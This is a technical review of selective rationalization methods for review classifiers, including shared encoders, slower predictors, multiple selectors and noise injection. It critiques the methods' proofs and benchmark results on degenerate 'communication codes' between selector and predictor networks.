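A word t is uninformative if learning that it is present never changes the probabilities of the labels, whichever other words are already known. The definition follows the Shapley value, a way of dividing credit among features that gives none to a feature that never contributes. It is strict, because a word like "not" is informative if it changes those probabilities in combination with even one other word. The definition applies to the original texts, not the rationales, so a comma can count as uninformative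 even when a selector uses it as a code.

Let h be the shared encoder, and f_g and f_p the linear layers of the selector and the predictor. The argument has four lemmas.

- **Lemma 1.** Adding an uninformative token t to X leaves the prediction the same, apart from an error that is zero at the optimum.
- **Lemma 2.** Adding t does not change the encoder's vectors for the original words. The prediction is the same, so the mask on those words must be the same, and f_g computes the mask separately for each word from its vector, so the vectors must be the same too.
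- **Lemma 3.** An uninformative token leaves the encoder's hidden state as it was. A recurrent encoder computes each state from the current word and the previous state, s_i = ψ(e_i, s_{i−1}), where e_i is the word's embedding. Inserting t before word i changes this to ψ(e_i, s_t). By Lemma 2 the two results are equal, so s_t = s_{i−1}.
- **Lemma 4.** In a rationale made only of uninformative tokens, no token changes the state, so the state keeps its starting value to the end. Any two such rationales therefore have the same vectors.

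Max-pooling then gives the same result for both rationales, and so does the predictor's linear layer:

f_p(h(Z)) = f_p(h(Z′)).

This result is Theorem 1. Its first three lemmas concern the selector's encoder, and the result applies to the predictor only because the two share that encoder. If the theorem were true, a predictor could not distinguish a lone comma from a lone full stop, so a code made of such marks would fail. The position of a mark could not serve as a code either, because the proof treats blanks as tokens that leave the encoder's state unchanged.

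### Where the proof fails

According to Lemma 2, equal predictions imply equal masks, but different masks can produce the same prediction. Suppose a review praises a beer's "gorgeous color" and "beautiful head", and the predictor gives "positive" a probability of 0.99 from either phrase alone. An extra comma could make the selector switch from one phrase to the other without changing the prediction.

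The lemma then relies on equal masks implying equal vectors, but different vectors can produce the same mask. The selector's layer reduces each word's vector, which has hundreds of entries, to a single score, so it discards almost everything in it. For example, a layer that adds two numbers gives 2 for both (2, 0) and (0, 2). Drawing a zero or a one from the score discards still more. The encoder can therefore change its vectors in many ways without changing the mask, and the predictor's layer may respond to those changes.

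Lemma 3 also needs the assumption that different states before a word always lead to different states after it. A GRU might not satisfy this, because its gates let it overwrite its state.

These gaps allow the selector to encode the label in its choice of tokens. Suppose every review contains both commas and full stops, neither is informative, and the full text determines the label. The selector keeps all the commas in negative reviews and all the full stops in positive ones. A large enough encoder can use some dimensions to identify the current token and others to combine that token with the label implied by the surrounding text. The selector's layer uses the combined dimensions, and the predictor's layer uses the token's identity. Every prediction is correct, which is the optimum that the theorem assumes, yet a comma and a full stop get opposite outputs. Lemma 2 can still hold, since an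 extra comma need not alter the other words' vectors. Lemma 3 fails because the state changes at the comma and the next word overwrites the change.

Even a true version of the theorem would not rule out degeneration. It compares meaningless rationales only with each other, so a selector could still keep real praise in positive reviews and a hyphen in negative ones. The predictor could then output "negative" for every meaningless rationale, as the theorem requires, and the model would still classify every review correctly. The paper's own example of degeneration, a lone hyphen selected from a negative review, is consistent with this strategy.

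The argument also assumes that training has reached the optimum, where the prediction equals P(Y|X). Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly analyze idealized models that fit the data perfectly. But they attribute degeneration to a predictor that fits bad selections early in training, and a result about the optimum cannot show that the model will get past that stage.

To check Lemma 3 visually, they fed the two strings "good . , smell" and "good , . smell" to encoders trained on beer aroma and plotted the first 40 dimensions of each token's vector. The punctuation marks were closer to "good" in the selector's encoder than in the predictor's. This supports the weaker claim that an encoder trained to select is less sensitive to punctuation, so a predictor that shares it may be too. But two invented strings are little evidence, and the proof needs equality, not just closeness.

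### Results on beer and hotel reviews

The table gives rationale F1 when each model selects about as many words as the annotators marked, followed by accuracy for RNP and FR. Distribution matching is Huang and colleagues' method of making a rationale affect a classifier much as the full text does.

| Dataset | F1, RNP | F1, distribution matching | F1, A2R | F1, FR | Accuracy, RNP | Accuracy, FR |
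|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 72.3 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 82.8 | 84.0 | 87.2 |
| Beer, aroma | 58.1 | 59.3 | 63.2 | 73.4 | 85.2 | 88.6 |
| Beer, palate | 65.5 | 52.0 | 57.4 | 67.0 | 90.0 | 89.7 |
| Hotel, location | 47.1 | 53.1 | 43.1 | 57.1 | 97.5 | 93.5 |
| Hotel, service | 33.5 | 43.3 | 37.2 | 44.8 | 97.5 | 94.5 |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 31.6 | 33.7 | 33.3 | 38.7 | 96.0 | 96.0 |

FR has the highest F1 in every row. It beats RNP by 7 to 15 points on five datasets and by 1.5 on palate. The paper doesn't report how much results vary across repeated runs, so the small lead on palate could be noise, but the consistent, larger lead on the other datasets probably isn't. On hotel location and service, FR's accuracy is 3 to 4 points below RNP's. This would be consistent with RNP relying partly on a code, but the annotated hotel sets have only 200 reviews each, so the gaps amount to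 six and eight reviews.

The comparison with A2R is less reliable. Yu and colleagues' A2R selected whole sentences, but Liu and colleagues rebuilt it to select single words. The rebuilt version does worse than RNP on palate, where A2R had its largest lead in the original paper.

A second comparison uses shorter rationales, of about 10% to 13% of the words.

| Aspect | F1, RNP | F1, CAR | F1, distribution matching | F1, FR |
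|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 56.2 | 59.9 | 64.7 | 63.2 |
| Aroma | 57.3 | 40.1 | 54.3 | 68.2 |
| Palate | 47.5 | 50.9 | 51.7 | 61.8 |

Liu and colleagues suggest that distribution matching does best on appearance because its selector receives the true label in training, which may help when the limit forces a model to leave out much of the evidence. They copied every score but their own from earlier papers. This matters most on palate, where FR leads RNP by 14.3 points here but by only 1.5 in the first table, for which they ran RNP themselves.

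### Sharing some of the layers

If sharing the encoder improves the rationales, sharing more of it should improve them further. Liu and colleagues tested this with three-layer encoders.

| Shared layers | F1, beer aroma | F1, hotel cleanliness | Accuracy, hotel cleanliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (RNP) | 63.7 | 9.4 | 97.0 |
| First | 65.4 | 7.6 | 96.0 |
| First and second | 74.2 | 21.8 | 97.0 |
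| Third | 64.1 | 34.0 | 97.0 |
| Second and third | 71.7 | 34.5 | 97.5 |
| All (FR) | 74.9 | 38.3 | 97.0 |

Full sharing gave the best F1 on both datasets, and again on aroma with four and five layers. These results are better evidence for the design than the comparison with other methods, because these models differ only in which layers they share.

FR's advantage over RNP depends on the encoder. On aroma, RNP's F1 rose from 58.1 with one layer to 71.0 with five, while FR's stayed between 73 and 76, so FR's lead shrank from 15.3 points to 3.7. On cleanliness, however, adding two layers lowered RNP's F1 from 31.6 to 9.4.

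RNP selected 9.8% of the words and annotators had marked 8.9%, so random selection would give an F1 of about 9.3, close to RNP's 9.4. The model still classified about 97% of the reviews correctly, and nobody had planted anything in the data or the networks. We can't tell from F1 whether the selector and predictor developed a code on their own or the selector picked a guest's praise for the staff or the breakfast, which also predicts the cleanliness rating.

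### Recovering from a misled predictor

Liu and colleagues repeated Yu and colleagues' test in which the predictor first trains only on the opening sentences of beer reviews. After 20 epochs of this training, FR reached an F1 of 52.9 on palate and 70.6 on aroma. RNP scored 0.6 on palate and 11.0 on aroma, and A2R scored 0.6 and 46.3.

The palate result is striking because A2R had failed there even without its hard-selection loss. But FR had an advantage from pre-training. Its selector shares the predictor's encoder, so pre-training the predictor also pre-trains most of the selector, while RNP's selector started from random weights. The opening sentences used for pre-training are mostly about appearance, but an encoder trained on them has presumably learned to recognize praise and complaints. Also, the scores for RNP and A2R come from the earlier paper, where models chose one sentence per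 review. Neither difference seems large enough to explain a gap of 52 points, but they make it hard to tell how much of it comes from sharing the encoder during joint training.

### A code planted in the selector

In the skewed-selector experiment, Liu and colleagues first train the selector instead of the predictor. They train it alone, as a classifier whose output is the mask value of the first token. As Wang, Deng and colleagues (2023) describe it, the selector must select the first token in texts of class 1 and leave it out in texts of class 0. This is a variant of the first-word code in which the label is encoded by whether the first token is selected.

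Pre-training stops once this signal matches the label in more than a chosen share of reviews, from 60% to 75%. Joint training then begins with an untrained predictor. In FR, only the predictor's linear layer is untrained, because the selector and predictor share an encoder. The experiment uses the palate aspect, where RNP and FR do about equally well from a normal start.

| Threshold for the signal | Accuracy, RNP | F1, RNP | Accuracy, FR | F1, FR |
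|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal start | 90.0 | 65.5 | 89.7 | 67.0 |
| 60% | 87.2 | 43.9 | 84.0 | 59.6 |
| 65% | 83.9 | 42.7 | 81.5 | 63.4 |
| 70% | 84.1 | 10.8 | 88.3 | 58.1 |
| 75% | 87.6 | 8.8 | 84.8 | 51.0 |

At the 75% threshold, RNP classified 87.6% of the reviews correctly, but its rationale F1 was only 8.8. RNP selected 14.7% of the words and annotators had marked 12.4%, so a random selection of the same size would have scored higher, at about 13.5. FR kept an F1 of 51.0 with slightly lower accuracy than RNP.

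This experiment shows more clearly than any earlier one in the field that a model can predict well with empty rationales. The color words in Yu and colleagues' demonstration may be weak evidence about the beer, and praise for a hotel's staff is weak evidence that the hotel is clean. Here the experimenters know the code because they planted it. They changed only the selector's starting weights, so the palate sentences were as informative as ever. As the planted signal got stronger, RNP's F1 fell by 35 points from the first threshold to the last, while its accuracy ended where it began. In the skewed-predictor test, by contrast, RNP's accuracy on palate dropped to 75.6%, so a developer could have noticed the problem without annotations.

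The case would be stronger if the paper reported how often the trained RNP still kept the first token in each class. Without that figure, the survival of that exact code is an inference from the low F1. Accuracy on the annotated palate reviews is also a poor measure of how well a model separates the classes, because 97.5% of those reviews are positive.

### The same test with short selections

In *Learning Robust Rationales for Model Explainability*, Hu and Yu (2024) made the experiment harder by keeping the penalties on length and fragmentation during pre-training. The original pre-training sets a target only for the first token, so the untrained predictor probably receives many other words at first and can learn from them. With the penalties, the selector already drops most of the text when joint training starts, so the predictor has fewer words to learn from besides the planted signal.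 Hu and Yu also tested all three beer aspects, using their own version of RNP.

| Threshold for the signal | F1 on aroma, RNP | F1 on aroma, FR | F1 on palate, RNP | F1 on palate, FR | Accuracy on palate, FR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 61.6 | 69.3 | 0.2 | 26.5 | 73.3 |
| 60% | 62.3 | 71.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 67.5 |
| 65% | 45.9 | 42.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 85.7 |
| 70% | 43.1 | 38.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 86.9 |
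| 75% | 1.9 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 83.7 |
| 80% | 2.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 83.9 |

FR largely loses its protection: on palate it collapses at the second-weakest setting, and on aroma it does no better than RNP once the threshold reaches 65%. Both models kept an F1 above 65 on appearance at every setting, but Hu and Yu explain that the first token is usually in the appearance passage, so a selection near the planted signal overlaps with the annotations.

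At the 70% threshold, FR's accuracy on palate was 86.9%, less than three points below its accuracy from a normal start, but its F1 was 0.4. High accuracy therefore doesn't rule out degeneration in FR either, although the 2022 paper claims that FR "does not suffer from degeneration as long as the predictive accuracy is high". If that were true, developers could detect degeneration by checking accuracy on a validation set, without annotated rationales. The result doesn't formally contradict Theorem 1, since a model with 86.9% accuracy may not be at the optimum. Hu and Yu were promoting a rival method, and they started every model from a selector built to fail. FR may form codes much less often from a normal start, where its rationale scores are good.

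### Failure cases

Liu and colleagues end their paper with three reviews that FR handled badly. In one, which has a positive palate score, the writer compliments the beer by comparing it to champagne. FR predicted "negative", an error that Liu and colleagues attribute to a lack of background knowledge.

In the other two cases, FR predicted the right label from the wrong passages. One hotel review implies that the guest found the room clean only through the word "comfortable", but FR selected words about the breakfast and the friendly staff. In a beer review, the writer described the aroma as "not a very strong" one but loved the beer, and FR selected strong praise unrelated to the aroma. Liu and colleagues describe the hotel case as a failure of logical reasoning and say the aroma case is similar.

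Correlated ratings seem a simpler explanation for both. Guests who like the staff also tend to rate the rooms as clean, so praise for the staff is informative under the paper's definition. The theorem therefore would not exclude it even if the proof were sound.

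## Slower predictors and several selectors

FR's shared encoder makes the selector and the predictor learn at nearly the same speed. Two methods from 2023 keep the networks separate. One slows the predictor's learning, and the other trains the predictor on the choices of several selectors. Neither method penalizes communication codes, so the first-word code would still bring the loss to zero. The methods can only make training less likely to end with such a code.

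### The learning-rate sweep

A network's learning rate sets how far its weights move at each training step. To motivate FR, Liu and colleagues trained RNP on beer aroma with five learning rates for each network and changed nothing else. The table gives rationale F1 for the 25 combinations.

| Selector's rate | Predictor at 0.0001 | Predictor at 0.00025 | Predictor at 0.0005 | Predictor at 0.00075 | Predictor at 0.001 |
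|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 46.9 | 39.0 | 43.1 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| 0.00025 | 55.4 | 46.0 | 41.5 | 49.0 | 47.3 |
| 0.0005 | 72.9 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 54.5 | 50.5 |
| 0.00075 | 72.1 | 67.6 | 58.5 | 58.1 | 50.5 |
| 0.001 | 62.0 | 60.6 | 59.1 | 52.6 | 48.1 |

RNP scored highest, 72.9, when the predictor's learning rate was one fifth of the selector's. With equal rates, it reached at most 58.1, which is also its score in the paper's main comparison. FR scored 73.4 in that comparison, so RNP with well-chosen learning rates came within half a point of it. Liu and colleagues preferred FR because tuning the two rates takes a lot of work.

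F1 depends on more than the ratio of the predictor's speed to the selector's. A predictor at half the selector's speed gave an F1 of 64.8 in one row and 59.1 in another. In the first column, the predictor's rate stays fixed, but F1 rises from 46.9 to 72.9 as the selector gets five times faster. Some of the benefit may therefore come from having a fast enough selector, not only from slowing the predictor.

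### Why a code needs a sensitive predictor

Decoupled rationalization (DR) turns the slower predictor into a method. Liu and colleagues justify it with the Lipschitz constant, which measures how sharply a function's output can change when its input changes. If f(Z) is the predicted probability of "positive" for a rationale Z, and d is a distance between rationales, the constant is

L = sup |f(Z) − f(Z′)| / d(Z, Z′),

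the largest ratio over all pairs of rationales. For example, suppose that the predictor gives one rationale a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. If the two are 0.4 apart, L must be at least 0.8 / 0.4 = 2. If they are only 0.05 apart, L must be at least 16.

A comma and a full stop mean almost nothing, so on this account they are close together, while praise and a complaint are far apart. A predictor therefore needs a large constant to separate a comma from a full stop, but only a small one to separate praise from a complaint. If the constant is kept small, the predictor can no longer predict accurately from a punctuation code, and the selector has to find words that differ more in meaning.

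To make this precise, let Z₀ come from a negative review and Z₁ from a positive one, with prediction errors ε₀ = f(Z₀) and ε₁ = 1 − f(Z₁). The definition of L then gives

d(Z₀, Z₁) ≥ (1 − ε₀ − ε₁) / L.

The theorem also assumes that for any tolerated probability of error there is a distance δ such that, if two rationales are at least δ apart, the probability that at least one is uninformative is no higher than that. If L is at most (1 − ε₀ − ε₁) / δ, the rationales must be at least δ apart, so they are probably both informative. For example, if ε₀ and ε₁ are both 0.1 and δ is 0.3, L can be at most 2.67.

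The proof only rearranges the definition, so the theorem's value depends on whether its assumption holds. Liu and colleagues support the assumption with hotel reviews, representing each rationale by the average of its word vectors. They find that human-annotated rationales from positive and negative reviews are much farther apart than randomly chosen words. According to the paper's appendix, however, they measured the distance between the averages of all the rationales in each class. Averaging about a hundred random selections per class brings the two class averages close together even if the individual selections differ a lot. The theorem is about individual pairs, which this measurement doesn't test.

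A trained selector also doesn't choose at random, so it may learn to pick the uninformative words that happen to be far apart. If it signals the label by picking praise in positive reviews and a hyphen in negative ones, the two may well be far enough apart for a smooth predictor to separate them.

### From a lower learning rate to a smaller constant

The same inequality can be written as

ε₀ + ε₁ ≥ 1 − d(Z₀, Z₁) · L.

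For the errors to add up to only 0.2, the product of the distance and the constant L must be at least 0.8. The selector can raise it by choosing rationales that are farther apart, and the predictor can raise it by becoming more sensitive. A distance of 0.4 with L = 2 is enough, and so is a distance of 0.05 with L = 16. Liu and colleagues argue that if the predictor learns slowly and the selector learns quickly, most of the increase will come from distance.

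The inequality gives the product only a minimum, so it doesn't support their claim that the product cannot exceed 1, which would mean that a larger distance leaves less room for L to grow. Since the most sensitive pair determines L, a pair that is farther apart can easily have a product above 1. A lower learning rate might therefore only delay the point at which the predictor becomes too sensitive.

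Some proofs connect learning rates to Lipschitz constants, but for simpler cases than DR. *Guiding Two-Layer Neural Network Lipschitzness via Gradient Descent Learning Rate Constraints* (2025) shows that gradient descent with certain decaying learning rates keeps a two-layer network's Lipschitz constant within a bound, with high probability. DR's predictor is a recurrent network whose inputs change as the selector learns, and DR sets a ratio between two learning rates rather than a decay schedule.

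For DR, the link between a slower predictor and a smaller Lipschitz constant is empirical. Liu and colleagues fixed the selector's learning rate on beer appearance at 0.0001 and tried seven rates for the predictor, from ten times the selector's rate to one fifteenth of it. They published the constants only in charts, without exact values. When the predictor was faster than the selector, its constant grew very rapidly, on an axis that runs to 60. When it was slower, the constant stayed far smaller. DR's constant was also much smaller than RNP's on all six beer and hotel datasets.

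These are estimates, because nobody can check every pair of rationales. Liu and colleagues took the gradient of the predictor's output at each rationale in the training set and reported the largest. If a predictor is nearly certain of its prediction when given either a comma or a full stop, small changes to either input barely affect its output. Its gradient can therefore be small at both points even though its output differs greatly between them, so the method can miss the sensitivity that a code requires.

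Liu and colleagues also tested the effect of the Lipschitz constant more directly, by limiting it without changing the learning rates. They applied spectral normalization, which rescales a layer's weights, to the final layer of RNP's predictor. F1 rose from 73.2 to 76.7 on appearance, from 64.9 to 68.5 on aroma and from 61.5 to 63.9 on palate, but accuracy fell by 0.8 to 5.4 points. DR raised F1 on the same aspects by 11.3, 12.4 and 5.9 points, with no loss of accuracy. Limiting one layer may have left the rest of the predictor too sensitive, or a slow predictor may help for reasons largely unrelated to the constant. The paper doesn't report constants for the normalized model, which would have helped to decide between these explanations.

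### The ratio and the results

DR sets the ratio of the two learning rates to the share of words selected:

predictor's rate = selector's rate × (selected words / all words).

If the selector keeps 15% of a review, the predictor's learning rate is 0.15 times the selector's. The reasoning is that a predictor should learn at a rate proportional to the information it receives. But 15% of the words can contain all the evidence, and Liu and colleagues call the rule a heuristic without a rigorous basis.

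The exact ratio doesn't seem to matter much. The experiments covered ratios of 1/5, 1/10 and 1/15 with five selector rates on three beer aspects, 45 settings in all. In 43 of them, F1 was higher than with equal rates, and in the other two it was 0.4 points lower. On aroma, the worst of the 15 slow-predictor settings (65.6) beat the best setting with equal rates (64.9). Together with the earlier sweep, this is good evidence that slowing the predictor improves RNP.

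The main results compare DR with RNP and FR at about the annotators' sparsity.

| Dataset | F1, RNP | F1, FR | F1, DR | Accuracy, RNP | Accuracy, DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 73.2 | 82.8 | 84.5 | 83.3 | 85.3 |
| Beer, aroma | 64.9 | 73.4 | 77.3 | 85.2 | 87.2 |
| Beer, palate | 61.5 | 67.0 | 67.4 | 85.2 | 85.7 |
| Hotel, location | 47.1 | 57.1 | 57.0 | 97.5 | 96.5 |
| Hotel, service | 33.5 | 44.8 | 47.2 | 97.5 | 96.0 |
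| Hotel, cleanliness | 31.6 | 38.7 | 41.8 | 96.0 | 97.0 |

DR improves on RNP by 6 to 14 points. Its lead over FR is at most 3.9 points, and the paper doesn't report how much scores vary between runs. They may vary quite a bit, since the rule gives a ratio close to 1/5 on appearance, but the best score at 1/5 in the sweep was 77.3, not 84.5. With shorter rationales, DR scored 68.0 on appearance, 63.2 on aroma and 65.3 on palate. This beats FR on appearance and palate but is five points behind on aroma, so neither method is clearly better at this length.

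The difference is much larger with pretrained networks. With BERT on the appearance aspect, RNP scored 14.7, FR 29.8 and DR 85.0. With ELECTRA-small, DR scored 87.2, 75.7 and 60.8 on the three aspects, compared with 18.0, 56.7 and 11.3 for FR. These gains from changing the learning rate suggest that the earlier failures were at least partly a training problem, although powerful encoders might still make codes easier to form.

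DR also did well in the tests that start one network badly. In the test that plants a code in the selector's first token, its F1 on palate was between 59.7 and 62.6, even at the 75% threshold, where RNP fell to 8.8. This fits the theory, because a slow predictor takes longer to learn the planted signal, giving the selector time to move away from it.

In the other test, DR scored 61.0 on palate after the predictor was pre-trained on opening sentences for 20 epochs, where FR had scored 52.9 and RNP 0.6. This is harder to explain, because one would expect a slow predictor to take longer to unlearn what it picked up in pre-training. Perhaps the pre-trained predictor already recognizes praise and complaints well enough for a fast selector to find the palate sentences before the predictor adapts to anything else.

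Slowing the predictor does not necessarily slow training. In the published training curves, DR's rationale F1 rises about as quickly as RNP's. RNP's training accuracy climbs faster at first, but its accuracy on separate development reviews ends up no higher than DR's, which looks like overfitting to early selections. Liu and colleagues contrast this with generative adversarial networks, where researchers have slowed the generator, rather than the network that evaluates its output, to make training converge. RNP converges easily, but it may converge to a poor solution.

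### Several selectors for one predictor

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue instead that the predictor goes wrong because it receives only what one selector chooses. Their multi-generator method (MGR) trains several selectors with one predictor.

1. Each of the n selectors, usually three, starts from different random weights and selects its own rationale from the same review.
2. The predictor classifies each rationale separately.
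3. The loss is the average of the n cross-entropies, and it trains all the networks.
4. After training, the developer keeps one selector and the predictor and discards the rest.

Using several selectors with one predictor can break a simple code in which an uninformative word signals the label. In one negative review, RNP selected the word "appearance", which the reviewer had typed as a heading. Suppose one selector tends to keep this word in negative reviews and another in positive ones. The predictor then receives the word with both labels and learns nothing from it. A real complaint is still associated with negative reviews, whichever selector picks it.

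But the selectors' codes don't have to conflict. One selector could signal "negative" with a hyphen, another with a comma and a third with the word "the", as long as none of them uses any of those tokens for "positive". The predictor can then learn all three codes and reach the minimum loss.

Liu and colleagues offer a theorem that the rationales of all the selectors together are at least as varied as those of any one selector, H(Zᵢ) ≤ H(Z₁, …, Zₙ). This inequality is true, but the three compatible codes satisfy it too. The predictor also never receives the rationales together, so their joint entropy isn't a direct measure of the variety it learns from.

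### The majority argument

A second theorem concerns correlated evidence. Suppose that a review contains real evidence and a misleading correlate, and each selector independently finds the real evidence with probability P. If k of the n selectors find it, the predictor earns a payoff of a on each rationale that matches what it has learned and b, which is smaller, on each that doesn't. Let α be how far the predictor has moved toward the real evidence, from 0 to 1. The total payoff changes with α at the rate

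(a − b)(2k − n),

so the predictor moves toward the real evidence if more than half of the selectors choose it. The probability of a wrong majority, for odd n, is

Σ C(n,k) Pᵏ (1 − P)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over all k below n/2.

Liu and colleagues estimate P at 0.67 for beer aroma. The probabilities below follow from that figure.

| Number of selectors | All wrong | Most wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
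| 3 | 3.6% | 25% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 20% |
| 9 | 0.005% | 14% |

The argument depends on most of the selectors going right, and using three selectors instead of one reduces the risk that most go wrong only from 33% to 25%, even though all three are very unlikely to go wrong together. This reduction seems too small to explain the large gains that MGR reports with three selectors.

The estimate of P is also doubtful. It comes from counting reviews. About half of the negative aroma reviews contain both kinds of evidence, and the rest supposedly contain only the real kind. But an untrained selector chooses words, not kinds of evidence, and annotators marked only 15.6% of the words as about aroma. If P is below one half, adding selectors makes a wrong majority more likely. With P = 0.4, for example, the risk rises from 60% with one selector to 65% with three.

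Independence is plausible only at the start, when the selectors have different random weights. Even then, they share an architecture and training reviews, so a pattern that is easy for one to learn is probably easy for the others. Once training starts, they all learn from the same predictor, so if it begins to reward commas, training pushes every selector toward choosing them. If the selectors' choices become perfectly correlated, using three gives no more protection than using one.

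MGR relies on its selectors becoming alike, since otherwise it would matter which one the developer keeps. Liu and colleagues found that the share of words on which two selectors differ fell from high to low over the first 1,000 training steps. On the beer subsets with weaker correlations, the first selector alone scored 83.7, 76.5 and 66.6 on appearance, aroma and palate, while the average over all selectors was 84.1, 76.5 and 66.9. Keeping one selector is therefore safe, but agreement doesn't show that they select the right words, because they would also agree if they had all converged on the same code.

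### What three selectors gain and cost

MGR's gains are large on the original beer reviews, where the ratings of different aspects are strongly correlated. The table gives rationale F1 with about 20% of the words selected. Inter-RAT is an earlier method that uses causal inference to remove misleading correlations.

| Aspect | RNP | Inter-RAT | MGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 42.0 | 68.6 | 79.8 |
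| Aroma | 43.5 | 52.8 | 71.9 |
| Palate | 27.8 | 36.4 | 57.3 |

The scores for the other two methods come from an earlier paper, but the gaps are far larger than MGR's own variation. Over five random seeds, its F1 had standard deviations of 0.6 to 1.8 points at this length. In the test with a predictor pre-trained on opening sentences, MGR's F1 on palate stayed between 60.4 and 64.4. The MGR paper doesn't include the test that plants a code in a selector.

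Three selectors and a predictor have twice as many parameters as RNP, and each training step requires three selections and three predictions. At inference, the model is no larger than RNP. To save memory, Liu and colleagues let the selectors share an encoder and differ only in their output layers. At 20% sparsity, this lowered F1 by less than a point on appearance and aroma but by 7.4 points on palate. With about 10% of the words selected, F1 on appearance dropped from 65.0 to 26.0.

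Adding selectors raised F1 on the correlated appearance reviews from 79.8 with three to 85.3 with five, but further additions made little difference, with 85.8 for seven and 85.6 for nine. These models also differ in their learning rates. MGR gives the i-th selector a rate of i times a base rate η, so that the selectors stay different for longer, and gives the predictor a rate of η/n, where n is the number of selectors. With three selectors, the predictor's rate is between 1/3 and 1/9 of the selectors' rates. With nine, it is between 1/9 and 1/81.

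### Too fast, or shown too little

MGR therefore also lowers its predictor's learning rate relative to its selectors', to a ratio at which DR works with a single selector. Liu and colleagues say the lower rate compensates for adding up several losses. But the loss they write down is already an average, and their optimizer, Adam, largely cancels out the overall size of the gradients, so the lower rate probably does slow the predictor.

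DR's F1 is 0.8 to 1.5 points higher than MGR's on all six datasets that both papers use. Differences this small could be noise, but they provide no evidence that three selectors work better than one with a slow predictor on these reviews. The strongest evidence for several selectors comes from the correlated reviews, but neither paper tests a slow predictor with one selector on those.

MGR's comparison of learning rates doesn't establish why different rates help. When all its selectors had the same rate, F1 was 81.5 on appearance, 74.9 on aroma and 57.2 on palate. Different rates raised palate to 66.6 but added only about two points on the other aspects. The gain on palate could come from more varied rationales, as the authors believe, or from selectors that learn two and three times as fast.

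The two diagnoses also overlap. A slow predictor trains on more of a selector's changing choices before it fits any of them closely, so it learns from more varied rationales even with one selector. Several selectors provide that variety at every step. To separate the two effects, one could train three selectors with a predictor learning at full speed, and one selector with a predictor learning at a third of that speed, on the same reviews.

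DR's recovery from a planted code shows that one selector can be enough. Hu and Yu's harsher version of that test, with short selections from the start, would show whether a slow predictor can recover when it is actually given too little text. If it can't, the method must also make the selector try other words, as later methods do by adding noise or rewarding exploration.

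## Perturbing the selected words and forcing the selector to explore

Training several selectors gives the predictor more varied rationales, but a single selector can do the same if something disturbs its choices. Two methods randomly replace some of the selected words before the predictor receives them. A third, PORAT, freezes the selector and the predictor in turn. Ruggeri and Signorelli's GenSPP searches for a selector by artificial evolution instead of gradient descent.

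### Random words in the rationale

Storek, Subbiah and McKeown (2023) argue in *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection* that a selector gradually learns the predictor's quirks, including which meaningless words move the prediction toward the correct answer. To make such words unreliable, they replace some of the selected words during training.

The choice of words to replace depends on TF-IDF, a score that is high for words frequent in one text but rare in the others. Let w_i be the score of word i in a text, w_max the highest score in that text and |d| the number of words in it.

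1. A random word replaces the selected word i with probability p|d| · (w_max − w_i) / Σ_j (w_max − w_j). These probabilities average p over the whole text, and the highest-scoring word always stays.
2. The new word comes from the vocabulary of the whole dataset. The draw favors words with low scores, to avoid adding words that strongly suggest a label.
3. The predictor receives the altered rationale. After training, it receives the selector's words unchanged.

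Suppose a four-word text has scores of 0 for "the", 0 for a comma, 1 for "beer" and 4 for "gorgeous", and that p is 0.2. The gaps to the highest score are 4, 4, 3 and 0, which add up to 11. "The" and the comma each have a 29% chance of being replaced, "beer" has a 22% chance and "gorgeous" has no chance.

Suppose the selector signals a negative review with a comma and a positive one with a full stop. If noise replaces the mark 29% of the time, the predictor can do no better than chance in those cases, and with balanced classes the loss rises from zero to 0.29 bits. The noise usually leaves distinctive words of praise or criticism unchanged, so selecting them can now give a lower loss than selecting punctuation.

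Some codes also survive the noise. A selector allowed to keep a fifth of the text could keep three commas instead of one, and the noise would replace all three only about 2% of the time. Each new word also takes the same position as the old one, so the noise doesn't affect codes based on position, such as the first-word code.

BeerAdvocate had asked for its reviews to be withdrawn, so Storek and colleagues built a new benchmark from film reviews, with 40,000 for training and 2,000 annotated ones for testing. Their model is A2R with a BERT encoder. It selects 20% of the words, except on MultiRC (questions about a passage) and FEVER (checking claims against evidence), where it selects 20% of the sentences.

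| Dataset | F1, no noise | F1, noise | Accuracy, no noise | Accuracy, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New film benchmark | 27.6 | 33.3 | 82.4 | 87.9 |
| Older film benchmark | 36.4 | 38.6 | 84.0 | 85.7 |
| MultiRC | 19.3 | 23.8 | 66.1 | 66.4 |
| FEVER | 36.7 | 39.5 | 82.1 | 78.2 |

The rationales became more plausible on all four datasets, meaning they agreed better with the human annotations. Accuracy fell on FEVER, even though Storek and colleagues used much less noise there (p = 0.05, compared with 0.2 or 0.3 elsewhere). The model also learned to avoid common words that occasionally matter, such as "film" in "the film is cast perfectly".

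On the new benchmark, noise helped more when training could adjust the selector's BERT weights. It raised F1 from 27.6 to 33.3 with adjustable weights, but only from 30.0 to 30.5 with fixed weights. The adjustable selector was therefore worse than the fixed one without noise and better with it, which fits the idea that capable selectors form codes more easily. But the adjustable selector's accuracy without noise had a standard deviation of 8.6 points over five runs, so noise may have helped simply by preventing some failed runs.

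Liu and colleagues object in their study of cross-entropy that noise injection can reward the wrong words. If the predictor does well on an altered rationale, training makes the selector more likely to choose the original words, even when the predictor succeeded because of words the noise added.

### A better rationale with a higher loss

Liu and colleagues trace poor selections to the cross-entropy loss, which adds the uncertainty H(Y|Z) to the predictor's divergence from the true probabilities. The selector learns only from this sum, so a good rationale can have a high loss just because the predictor hasn't been trained on it.

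For example, suppose one sentence makes a positive label 95% likely and another makes it 85% likely, but the predictor has trained only on the weaker sentence. It correctly predicts 85% from the weaker sentence, but only 60% from the stronger one.

| Sentence | True probability | Predictor's probability | H(Y\|Z), bits | Divergence, bits | Loss, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 95% | 60% | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
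| Weaker | 85% | 85% | 0.61 | 0 | 0.61 |

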